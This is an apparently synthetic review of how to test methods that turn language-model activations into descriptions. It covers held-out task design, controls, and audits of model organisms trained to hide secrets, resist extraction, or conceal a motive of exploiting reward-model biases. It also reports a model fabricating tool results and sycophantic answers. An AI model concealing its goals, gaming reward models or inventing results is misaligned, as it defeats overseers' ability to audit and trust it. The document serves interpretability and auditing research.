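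Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training data has limited diversity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists generalisation of the learned mapping from activations to text as one of the method's open problems.

### The classification test for activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues held out seven complete datasets and trained on seven others: Geometry of Truth and Relations for true and false statements, SST-2 for sentiment, MD Gender for gender, SNLI for entailment, and one dataset each for named entities and verb tense. The table lists each held-out task and the most similar training question, if there is one.

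| Held-out task | Example question | Similar question in training |
|---|---|---|
| Language of a text | "Is this text written in English?" | None |
| Topic of a news story | "Is this article about Sports?" | None |
| Singular or plural subject | "Is this sentence referring to one individual?" | None |
| Headlines about Donald Trump | "Is this headline about Donald Trump?" | "Does this text mention London?" |
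| Headlines about Barack Obama | "Is this headline about Barack Obama?" | The same |
| Headlines about China | "Is this headline about China?" | The same |
| Gender of a historical figure | "Is this person a male?" | "Am I reading about a male person here?" |

They took 250 examples from each held-out dataset and asked about each one three times, with wordings drawn at random, so each task had 750 answers. The oracle received a single activation, from the token just before the end-of-text marker. "Yes" and "No" were correct about equally often, so guessing would score about 50%.

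The full oracle beat both an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions and an untrained copy of the model, which scored close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues show the scores in a chart, but *Reading Between the Layers*, a replication and extension by a single researcher, gives figures for the same tasks. Based on these figures, the released oracles averaged about 65% for Qwen3-4B and 70% for Qwen3-8B, well above chance but not high. An oracle that knew the answer to 30% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 65%.

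Neither comparison isolates the ability to interpret activations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the untrained model probably failed because of the prompt format, not because it was fundamentally unable to do the tasks. The oracle trained only on system-prompt questions was trained mostly on conversational answers, while the full oracle was also trained on yes-or-no questions, so some of the full oracle's advantage may come from familiarity with the format. A fairer comparison would add unrelated yes-or-no questions to the system-prompt training.

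*Reading Between the Layers* also describes oracles that receive activations from three or six layers at once. They performed about as well as the released oracles on the seven trained tasks, but on the held-out tasks the best six-layer version for Qwen3-4B averaged 76.4%, more than 11 points above the released oracle. A developer who tested only on new items from the training datasets would have seen little reason to prefer the six-layer version.

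The largest gains were in identifying a text's language and telling singular from plural, where accuracy rose from about 60% to between 80% and 90%. The researcher suggests that a model may compute these properties in layers that a single-layer oracle does not receive. If so, the low scores may be due to missing information rather than a failure to interpret a new question. A linear probe trained on the same activations can help distinguish between these explanations. If the probe scores 95% where the oracle scores 60%, the information was present and the oracle failed to use it.

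### When the dataset is new but the ability is not

Four of the seven held-out tasks closely resemble something in the training data, and the gender task is the clearest case. In the training example that Karvonen and colleagues print, a short biography ends "This text is about Max Landis", so an activation from near the end lies on or next to the man's name. In the held-out example, about historical figures, the entire text is a name, "Margaret of Clisson". In both examples, the oracle has to infer gender from an activation on or near a name, so only the dataset is new.

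The three headline tasks resemble the training questions about whether a text mentions a given place or person. The questions aren't identical, because a headline can mention Obama without being about him. But if most of the headlines with the answer "No" don't contain his name, an oracle can do well by detecting the name.

Language identification does seem to be a new question. The appendix of *Activation Oracles* lists no language dataset for training and puts language identification among the tests. *Reading Between the Layers* also treats it as a task that the oracles never saw. The main text of *Activation Oracles* gives "a sentence in a specific language" as an example of what the classification data contains, which could suggest that the oracle trained on it, but this is most likely a loose description of the whole collection.

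Even so, the oracle probably had some indirect training in identifying languages. The chat logs in its context-prediction data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains conversations in many languages. To predict the words around an activation from a Dutch conversation, an oracle has to produce Dutch. Training therefore encouraged it to recognize an activation's language, even though it was never asked to name the language. Context prediction covers so many subjects that it probably provides similar indirect training for most properties of ordinary text.

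This overlap doesn't seem to have made the test easy. The Qwen3-4B oracle scored about 60% on both language identification and singular and plural, and it averaged 65% overall, so it must have averaged about 67% on the other five tasks. But four of the seven scores mainly measure transfer to a new dataset, so the average over all seven should not be used as evidence about new kinds of question.

To hold out an ability, a developer has to group datasets by what they test before dividing them. For example, all the datasets about gender would stay on the same side of the split, as would all those about named people and places. Some groups should serve as validation tasks and others as test tasks. The developer still has to check the documents separately for overlap.

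The number of tasks limits the precision of the result. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of seven has a standard error of 10/√7, or 3.8 points, however many examples each task contains. That calculation assumes the tasks are sampled randomly and independently. The three headline tasks are so alike that their scores are probably correlated, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

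Testing an ability on only one dataset can also mislead. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found some signal on tasks close to the training data but got little use out of the released oracles on safety-relevant tasks. In one test, the oracle had to separate sycophantic answers, which go along with a user's opinion, from other answers. Its AUC was 0.60. AUC is the probability that the oracle gives a higher score to a randomly chosen sycophantic answer than to a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. Bauer and colleagues measured 0.83 for the original oracle on a different sycophancy test. A developer who held out only one of these tests could conclude that oracles detect sycophancy poorly or fairly well, depending on which test it was.

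### What happens when the training mixture grows

If varied training teaches an oracle a general skill, adding new kinds of training data should improve its scores on tasks outside that data. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four versions of their system: the untrained model, an oracle trained on system-prompt questions, one trained on system-prompt questions and classification, and one trained on the full mixture of those two and context prediction.

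They compared the versions on twelve combinations of a model and an evaluation. The evaluations included the held-out classification tasks and the secret-keeping models. The full mixture did best in ten of the twelve, and in the other two it was within the margin of error of the best version. If the three trained versions were equally good and the twelve results were independent, the full mixture would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of doing best in at least ten. The results aren't independent, because the same oracle appears in several of them, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

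The full mixture is also larger, so Karvonen and colleagues controlled for the amount of training data in a comparison on Qwen3-8B. They trained one oracle on 400,000 system-prompt and classification examples. They trained another on 400,000 examples, 60% of which were context prediction, leaving only 160,000 with questions and labelled answers. The second oracle did better on most measures, even though it had less than half as much of the data that most resembles the tests. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

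So the improvement doesn't come only from having more data. Karvonen and colleagues attribute it to diversity, and they may be right, but the experiment changes the type of data as well as its variety. Context prediction might be a better training task than classification. To test diversity more directly, a developer could keep the number of classification examples fixed and draw them from one, three or seven datasets.

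*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that training on nearby tokens encourages text inversion, which could also explain the gain. Text inversion would help with most of the held-out classification tasks, since an oracle that can recover a headline can classify whether it is about China. It is a weaker explanation for the gains on fine-tuned models whose secrets do not appear in the text. The ablation is therefore good evidence that a broader mixture improves scores on untrained tasks, but weaker evidence about what the oracle has learned.

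Bauer and colleagues found that the choice of questions matters too. They thought Pan and colleagues' dataset encouraged vague answers, because activations often don't contain the details needed to answer its questions. They replaced it with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part. The oracle received activations from the first part. Replacing only this dataset raised the average score on AObench, their set of eleven evaluations, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Changing the source of the context-prediction text from web pages to the model's own reasoning raised it to only 0.274.

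The new data is also closer to the tests, because it consists of questions about a model's reasoning and several AObench tasks are about reasoning too, such as predicting whether the model is about to change course. Part of the gain may come from that similarity. However, most individual tasks improved over the full series of changes, and no single task accounted for the result.

Bauer and colleagues used AObench to compare datasets, layers and the strength of the injected activations, so it served as validation data and can no longer be a held-out test for this system. They also suggest that developers turn suitable evaluation tasks into training tasks, which would then no longer be held out either. A developer who follows their recipe needs some test tasks that were not used to develop it.

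### How far is "out of distribution"?

Researchers call a test out of distribution when its examples come from a different source or follow a different pattern from the training data. There is no agreed way to measure this difference, and the term can cover very different challenges. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, use it for both a gender question on new names and the activations of a model fine-tuned to keep a secret.

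The similarity of questions' embeddings doesn't reliably measure how distant a test is from the training data, because "Is this person a male?" and "Is this person a nurse?" are worded almost identically but require different knowledge. Measuring distance by the drop in score would be circular, because a test would count as distant only if the oracle did badly on it.

A published table of training and test tasks lets readers judge for themselves whether a task is new, without relying on a single number. Karvonen and colleagues' appendix comes close. It gives a source, sample text, question and answer for each classification task, which is enough to find the overlap between the two gender tasks. But it doesn't mark which tasks were used for training, so readers have to check it against two other lists. A better table would mark the training tasks and include the token positions and layers,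 the model that produced the activations, and the nearest training task for each test. For context prediction, which has no fixed set of questions, it would have to list the corpora and their languages.

Retraining can settle some of the disagreements that remain after judging overlap by eye. A developer who suspects that the gender dataset explains the result on historical figures can retrain without it and compare the scores. If accuracy falls from 80% to 55%, the result depended heavily on that dataset. If accuracy barely changes, the overlap mattered less than it appeared to. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 GPU-hours to train the Qwen3-8B oracle, so retraining without each of the seven classification datasets in turn would take about 70. Shorter runs might be enough, because Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement on their evaluations within the first tenth of training.

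## Holding out the answer from the text

Even on new documents and a new kind of question, a verbalizer can succeed by text inversion, because the text often contains the answer. A perfect score would then show only that the activation preserved the words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full input would score highly on all five of their quantitative tests, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another. Verbalizers do copy from the source text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA the activations from 12 consecutive positions, its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the usual version, which receives one activation.

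On the third view of a clean test, the tester must know the answer, but nobody should be able to work it out from the text that the target model processed. These requirements conflict because most of what a tester knows about an activation comes from that text. Researchers have got round this by training a secret into the target model, choosing facts about a text that the target model can't state, or measuring how the model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes.

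### Training a secret into the target model

The best-known secret-keeping model organisms are named after Taboo, a board game in which players describe a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built 20 of them as follows:

1. They drew a secret word from a list of 1,000 common English nouns.
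2. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote conversations in which an assistant hints at the word and a user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint.
3. They checked that no conversation contained the word or a close variant.
4. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 9B on the conversations.

Because the word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, the model has to infer it from the hints. Afterwards it gives new hints for the word but does not confirm even a correct guess.

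*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) later added two more kinds of organism. One gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. The other obeys a hidden instruction, such as replying in Polish, written in the prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The training data for all three also includes attempts to extract the secret, so that the model learns to resist them.

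| Organism | Main fine-tuning data | How text could still give the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 300 conversations with hints | A reader can guess the word from the hints |
| User gender | 500 first-person questions with suitable answers | The model's advice may suggest the gender |
| Side constraint | 43,000 prompts with an encoded instruction | A reader can decode the instruction |

The tester also has to check that the model has learned the secret. Otherwise, a failed description may only mean that there was nothing to find. Cywiński and colleagues gave each organism a task that requires the secret. For example, they asked the Taboo model to pick any word and give hints for it, and asked the gender model two-option questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. The organisms did far better than the original models, and about as well as original models that had the secret in their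 prompt.

Whether the answer is absent from the text depends on where the tester takes the activation. In the first Taboo study, a separate language model read the organism's hints and guessed the word correctly 54.5% of the time. The better of the two interpretability methods got 16.5% with its top guess. If the activation comes from the middle of a hint, a verbalizer could recover the hint and guess the word from it. Later testers avoided this by taking the activation before the model had replied. The standard activation oracles got their best Taboo results from the token that opens the assistant's turn, after a prompt that just asked for the word. Bazzani and Mossing used the same position, with 100 prompts for each of 20 organisms built on Qwen3-8B.

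The side constraint is harder to defend as a test of this kind, because the prompt contains the answer in encoded form. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor model that can't decode Base64, but that choice doesn't limit what a verbalizer can decode. The activation oracle for this task started as a copy of Llama-3.3-70B, which could decode some Base64 before any fine-tuning. The oracle did best when given activations from the whole prompt, so it could have recovered the encoded string from them and decoded it. A stricter version would replace Base64 with arbitrary code words whose meanings the organism learns only in fine-tuning.

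### Why ordinary chat data goes into the mix

Fine-tuning on a few hundred conversations about one word can change a model's activations even on unrelated prompts. A method that reads activations would then find the secret more easily than it would in a realistic model. To prevent this, Cywiński and colleagues added ten unrelated conversations to the Taboo and gender data for every one that introduces the secret.

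Such traces can be strong. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took Taboo organisms built on four open models and subtracted the original model's activation from the organism's at the same token. They gave the difference to an NLA that had trained only on the original model. The descriptions named the secret word for most organisms, even though the prompts had nothing to do with the game. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, which looks more like a general mark left by fine-tuning than active reasoning about the secret word.

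Mixing in ordinary data can also weaken the behaviour the tester wants to study. Chat made up half of the fine-tuning data for the six bad-advice models that the oracle's developers audited, and only one of the six gave harmful answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate (18%). No one has established that ten to one is the right ratio for a secret word, so testers should report the ratio they used and repeat the check for the secret after mixing.

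### How activation oracles compare with other methods

The full-mixture oracle beat the best interpretability baseline on all three secret-keeping tasks. Compared with baselines of every kind, it matched or beat the best one on three of four auditing tasks, including the audit of the bad-advice models, but fell short on one of the secret-keeping tasks. The strongest baseline on the secret-keeping tasks was prefilling, which requires no access to activations. A tester writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue.

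The comparison with the baselines isn't quite fair. The oracle answered the question directly, whereas each baseline only supplied evidence to a small auditor model, which had to guess the answer. For the side constraint, GPT-4.1 also rewrote the oracle's answers as short phrases to fit the grading rubric. Giving every method's output to the same auditor would remove much of this difference.

On Taboo, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of token. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with the single activation that opens the assistant's turn. Using more tokens helped the full oracle on the gender task, where its accuracy rose from 97.0% to 99.5% with the last ten. The developers reported the best option for each task, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose tokens this way. A tester should choose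 the position on some model organisms and report the score on others.

Gender also has only two possible answers here. A verbalizer that always output "female" would score 100% on one organism and 0% on the other, so the test should include both and report their scores separately.

Testers can plant ordinary facts as well as secrets. PersonaQA is a dataset of 100 fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The oracle's developers made their own version, fine-tuned target models on 500 short biographies and interviews per person, then gave the models only a name. To stop an oracle guessing the facts from the name, they shuffled them between people, so a character called Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy.

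Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. It's hard to say whether 14% is poor, because the facts may not have been in the activations. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions in the format they had trained on, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would score 50%. The check that a model has learned a fact should therefore include questions in more than one format.

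### Attributes the target model can't report

Model organisms are artificial, and most hide one narrow thing. Bazzani and Mossing avoided fine-tuning the target model by using facts about ordinary text that Qwen3-8B seems to represent but can't reliably state. Each fact would help a model predict the next word, so the activations plausibly encode it, but assistants have probably had little training in stating it.

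| Attribute | Texts | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a blog's author | 901 posts | 10–19, 20–29, 30 or over |
| Period of a book | 996 excerpts | 1700–1780, 1780–1860, 1860–1920 |
| Native language of an essay's writer | 849 essays in English | Nine languages |

Documents that stated or directly implied the answer were removed first. If the answer is the writer's age, for example, a post that begins "I turned 17 yesterday" would have to be removed. It's less clear whether to remove a post about homework, which makes some ages more likely but doesn't establish which is right. Because of such unclear cases, a published list of the removed documents would help other testers.

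They then checked that the attributes were hard for the target model to report. Qwen3-8B guessed each attribute from the text, using 32 wordings of the question, and then from NLA descriptions of activations at four to eight random positions. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Qwen3-8B was the reader both times, so a more capable reader can't explain the improvement.

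The same check fails for Claude Opus 4.8, which was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was even with descriptions. An NLA would have little to add if Opus 4.8 were the target model. Bazzani and Mossing expect these tests to work for models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability and recommend finding new attributes for stronger ones. Suitable attributes may become scarce, since each must be useful enough for the model to represent, too hard for the model to report, and already labelled in some dataset.

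Opus's success also shows that the texts contain enough evidence for a stronger model to infer the answers. Bazzani and Mossing ruled out only answers that Qwen3-8B could give when prompted, and prompting may underestimate what it could do with training. The NLA's verbalizer is a copy of Qwen3-8B that was trained on descriptions of web pages written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those descriptions may well have included remarks on period or style, and the verbalizer may have learned from them to comment on things that Qwen3-8B wouldn't mention. To test this, a developer could train another copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same descriptions from the text, then compare the two. If the text-trained copy did equally well, the improvement would come from training on Sonnet's descriptions and not from access to activations.

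Despite this weakness, the tests can detect a decline that reconstruction scores miss. Scores on historical period rose over the first 100 iterations of joint training, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. A developer who tracked only FVE would have kept training and ended up with an NLA that was worse at this task.

### Facts about what the model would have done

A transcript records one run of a model, so it doesn't show how the model would have answered a different prompt. A tester can find out by running the model again with the changed prompt. Bazzani and Mossing based their hint-influence test on this.

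They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions in one prompt. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. They ran the last question five times with the misleading mark and five times without it, and kept only items with a consistent answer in at least four of the five runs. The mark had influenced Qwen3-8B if the model chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and had not if the model gave the same wrong answer in both conditions.

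The final set has 438 items of each type, matched on difficulty. Every item has a misleading mark and a wrong answer, so neither feature distinguishes the types. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked similar, but the task was to say whether the squares marked correct answers, which anyone who knows the subjects can tell from the prompt.

Matching on difficulty matters because influenced items are, by definition, ones that Qwen3-8B gets right on its own. Without matching, a description that mentioned only the topic could reveal the type if some topics were easier. But even with matching, a description could point to an influenced item without mentioning the hint, by saying that the model can answer the question correctly. The judge could use this or any other difference it found between the types, because it read each description alongside 48 others labelled by type. A more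 specific test would add a third group of items, which Qwen3-8B gets right on its own and where the hint doesn't influence its answer.

The score is the AUC. With 438 independent items of each type, random guessing would score between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of tests. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 iterations of training, and none of the changes to the NLA recipe helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do under another prompt. They cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, predicted the effect of prompt edits no better than a method that used only the transcript. This test alone is therefore a poor way to find out whether a verbalizer works at all, because even a perfect one might score poorly.

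Their fabrication test also concerns behaviour. They wrote 62 clerical tasks that Qwen3-8B could not complete because a tool was broken or information was missing, and kept the cases where it reliably invented a result without saying so. A judge looked for signs in the descriptions that the model represented the result as false, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge flagged only about 1% of transcripts without a fabrication.

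Here the tester knows that the result is invented, but anyone who reads the transcript and notices that the tool failed can also tell. The tester doesn't know whether Qwen3-8B represented the result as invented at that moment, so a low score could mean either that the NLA failed to report this or that Qwen3-8B had no such representation. Results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare NLA designs.

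### An audit in which the verbalizer shared the secret

The hardest case to classify is the audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training. Its developers first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. An auditor succeeds by establishing that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models.

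Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. Auditing agents that could use the NLA found the hidden motive even when they couldn't search the organism's training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help them. Some NLA descriptions named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

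There are good reasons to call this clean. The NLA's corpus did not include the documents, and neither the agents nor the NLA had labels describing the motive. Starting the NLA from weights with no exposure to the secret would also test a less realistic procedure, since a company auditing its own model would start from that model.

The verbalizer could describe things that aren't encoded in the activation, because it began as a copy of a model that had trained on the documents. Suppose an activation encodes only that a recipe contains chocolate. The verbalizer could add that chocolate in recipes is a known reward-model bias, using what it retained from the fictional paper. The description would be true of the organism, but only the information about chocolate would have come from the activation. The comparison with the sparse autoencoder doesn't rule this out, because the autoencoder didn't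 start with any knowledge of the paper.

Memory alone probably does not explain the result. The NLA from the later layer started from the same weights and also mentioned biases, so if the verbalizer were only connecting biases to the remembered paper, that NLA should have made the connection too.

Whether the audit is clean depends on the claim it is used to support. It is good evidence that auditors with a model's weights can find a hidden motive without its training data, regardless of whether the knowledge came from the activation or the verbalizer. It is weaker evidence that a particular activation contained the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret their result to mean that NLA training drew out knowledge the organism already had, but that interpretation is compatible with either source.

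Swapping the models would help show whether a description comes from the activations or from the NLA's own memory. An NLA that started from the ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 would have no memory of the fictional paper, so if it described the exploitation of reward models when given the organism's activations, that information would probably have come from the activations. Conversely, the organism's NLA could describe the ordinary model's activations on a chocolate recipe. If it mentioned the Oxford study, it would be drawing on its own memory.

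This requires an NLA to work on a model it wasn't trained for. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA often still works after its model has been lightly fine-tuned. On prompts about the game, average FVE for Taboo organisms changed by between −0.05 and +0.10 for three of the four models, but fell by 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B. The original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much heavier additional training. If an NLA trained on the ordinary Haiku failed to find the motive, a tester would need to check the NLA's FVE on the organism before concluding that the motive wasn't in the activations.

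### Holding out whole organisms

The standard activation oracles were never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations, so every organism was new to them. That is no longer true once developers use organisms for training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained released NLAs further on differences between Taboo organisms and their original models, with an extra reward whenever a description contained the secret word. They used six organisms for training, seven to choose settings and a checkpoint, and seven for the final test.

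Splitting the prompts instead would have been useless because all 140 training prompts for an organism have the same correct answer, so a verbalizer could learn to recognise the organism and repeat its word. At tokens before the user's prompt, an organism's difference vector is the same for every prompt, so a random split would put identical vectors with identical answers in both training and test sets.

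On the seven test organisms built on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of other organisms' words mostly stayed below 2%, so the increase did not come from the NLA just listing more nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, mainly for words that the NLA had already named occasionally.

Seven validation organisms are a small sample, however many prompts each receives. At tokens before the user's prompt, the NLA tended to name an organism's word on nearly every prompt or on almost none. With two training runs, one organism switching from failure to success in one run moved the average by 1/14, about 7 percentage points. Testers should publish a score for each organism and calculate uncertainty across organisms.

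The choice of words can also distort the result. Before the extra training, the NLAs mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", in descriptions of all the organisms, so a hit on either word meant little. Both happened to be in the training group, but a developer can avoid relying on luck by counting how often each candidate word appears in descriptions of the original model and excluding the common ones before making the split.

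Holding out a whole Taboo organism still tests a familiar task, because the organism plays the same game and hides another common noun. The extra training seems to have suited that task in particular. On the Qwen2.5-7B test organisms, descriptions named the secret word more often after the extra training, but they mentioned hints and concealment less often, by 9 percentage points on average and 56 at the worst token position. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding might find the mentions of concealment more useful. Developers who train on Taboo should therefore also test on an organism with a different kind of secret, such as the user's gender, and preferably on one that isn't public, because several groups now develop their systems on the same Taboo words.

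## Showing that a description draws on the activation

A correct description may not have come from the activation, even when the documents and questions are new and the answers are absent from the text. A verbalizer is a language model, so it can also draw on what it learned in training. Suppose an activation comes from a prompt about someone called Giulia Rossi, and the question is which country she lives in. A verbalizer that recovers only the name from the activation will guess Italy and will often be right.

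On the fourth view of a clean test, each item therefore needs controls, extra runs in which the tester removes or replaces the activation, or gives the text to a reader that has no activation. The difference between the verbalizer's score and the control scores is the evidence that the description draws on the activation.

The claim that a description depends on the activation and the claim that it conveys privileged information need separate evidence. A description depends on the activation if a different activation would have produced a different description. Privileged information is information that people can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A verbalizer that recovers the whole input text depends completely on the activation, but someone who has the transcript learns nothing new from it.

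### Benchmarks that a model can pass without activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether common benchmarks require privileged information. They used six categories of factual questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers. For example, the target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency.

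The comparison covered two methods, Patchscopes (2024) and LIT, a verbalizer by Pan and colleagues. Patchscopes needs no training. It copies one token's activation into a model that is processing another prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model continue. LIT receives the activations of every token at one layer. The baseline was the same language model, given the input text and the question but no activations.

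| Method | Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only baseline | Input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT only matched the baseline on Llama and fell below it on Ministral. Patchscopes did much worse, even though it had one attempt per layer of the receiving model and only one had to be correct.

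Results varied around the averages, with LIT significantly better than the baseline in three of the 12 combinations of model and category and significantly worse in three. The three wins might reflect privileged information, but they might also reflect the scoring rule, which counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. LIT had been trained to give short answers, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gives the answer.

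Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contained enough of the text for a verbalizer to use. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, so LIT could have got its score entirely by text inversion, although the experiment doesn't prove that it did. With only one activation, the reconstructions were poorer, and this two-step method scored lower than Patchscopes in three of the six categories.

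To find a case where the text would not be enough, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, the dataset of fictional people that the developers of activation oracles adapted for their own tests. They made three versions and fine-tuned a target model on each. These are the scores for naming a person's country with Llama:

| Version | Names and facts | Text-only baseline | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Facts are typical for the name | 36% | 72% |
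| Shuffled | Same facts, dealt out at random | 2% | 3% |
| Fantasy | Invented names and invented answers | 0% | 0% |

LIT scored twice as high as the baseline on the original version, but results on the shuffled version suggest that it was not reading the target's knowledge. The shuffled target had learned different facts about the people, and LIT almost never reported them. Verbalizers that received the shuffled target's activations scored better against the original facts than against the shuffled ones, so they were probably guessing from the names.

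The zeros for the fantasy version are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the facts, but a fact that a model can state may still be missing from a particular set of activations. A verbalizer would also struggle to name an invented country it had never come across. Some verbalizers can recover shuffled facts, since activation oracles got some of them right on their developers' version.

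In a further experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the verbalizer itself on the fantasy data. LIT averaged 24% over the six attributes when the target had also learned this data, and 27% when it had not. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero when the target had not learned the data. That seems too strict, because the enlarged dataset had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so a verbalizer that knew only the list of answers could get 10% or more by guessing. Still, LIT's score did not fall when the target lacked the knowledge, so the score wasn't measuring the target's knowledge.

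Li and colleagues conclude that verbalization may still be useful, but that testers need benchmarks that separate information in the target model from information in the verbalizer.

### Text inversion in activation oracles

Because context prediction trains activation oracles to recover nearby words, Jakkli and colleagues tested how well an oracle performed when those words didn't reveal the answer. They collected about 2,300 points at which Qwen3-32B was about to change course in its reasoning, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After they discarded the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained.

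The oracle picked up information beyond the tokens it was reading from. A language model given only those tokens got none of 181 cases right, and it got 51 right when it was also given the user's prompt. The oracle got more right in both comparisons. But the extra information could still have come from earlier text.

Another of their tests held the local text constant while varying the model's situation. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a fact needed for the solution. They then took 54 neutral phrases from the target's responses, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur with either version. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It missed the difference, but the activations may not have contained one. A linear probe could check this.

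Jakkli and colleagues also edited the target model's earlier reasoning so that the model changed course for a new reason, but they kept the tokens whose activations the oracle read the same. In 15 such cases, whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

### What each control rules out

No single control covers every alternative explanation. The table assumes that the verbalizer does clearly better with the right activation than under the control.

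| Control | What the tester changes | What it rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activation | Removes the activation and keeps the question | Guessing from the question or from the verbalizer's own knowledge | Text inversion |
| Mismatched activation | Uses an activation from an unrelated item | Descriptions vague enough to fit most items | Recognising the topic |
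| Hard negative | Uses a similarly worded text with a different answer | Recognising only the topic | Text inversion |
| Text-only reader | Gives a reader the text and no activation | Inferences that this reader could make from the text | A verbalizer that knows more than the reader |
| Same text, different models | Runs one text through several target models | Text inversion | A general mark left by fine-tuning |
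| Swap with fixed options | Exchanges two activations and keeps the question and options | A preference for certain options | Text inversion |

The control without an activation is the easiest to run, and it can completely change the interpretation of a result. Qwen3 models have learned facts about politically sensitive subjects in China, but when asked, they lie or refuse to answer. Jakkli and colleagues hoped that an oracle would extract these facts from the target's activations. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has learned them too. On prompts about Falun Gong and Tiananmen Square, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its fine-tuning had loosened the censorship. Without the control, Jakkli and colleagues could have mistaken facts stored in the oracle's own weights for information read from the target.

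Removing the activation has a weakness as a control, because a verbalizer that has always received one may produce nonsense without it. Its score would then drop because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of how much it normally uses the activation. A mismatched activation, taken from another item, avoids this problem because the input still looks normal.

The replacement has to come from a different document. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how well probes could read specific facts from activations and, as a control, scored the probes against the activation in the next row of the table. The control should have scored at chance but reached 0.163, because neighbouring rows often came from the same document and contained the same facts. When Dingeto shifted the rows by half the dataset instead, the score fell to chance. An inflated control score makes the activation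 seem less informative than it is.

### Hard negatives

A random mismatch is easy to beat. If one text is about lending a book and the other about a volcano, a verbalizer needs only the topic to tell them apart. Lek and colleagues used similarly worded pairs instead. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the question is "Who lent the book?" A judge answers it once from the description of the right text and once from the description of its near-twin, the hard negative. The score is the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the judge gives the correct answer:

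$$S = \log\frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and each $z$ is a description. If both descriptions mention only that someone lent a book, the judge gives Alice a probability of 0.5 each time, and the score is log 1 = 0. If the first description names Alice as the lender and the second names Bob, the judge might give Alice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The score is then log 9, or 2.20 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

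A judge with no description at all provides a midpoint, which splits the score into a gain from the right description and a penalty from the wrong one:

$$S = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid \text{none})}}_{\text{gain}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(y \mid \text{none})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}}_{\text{penalty}}$$

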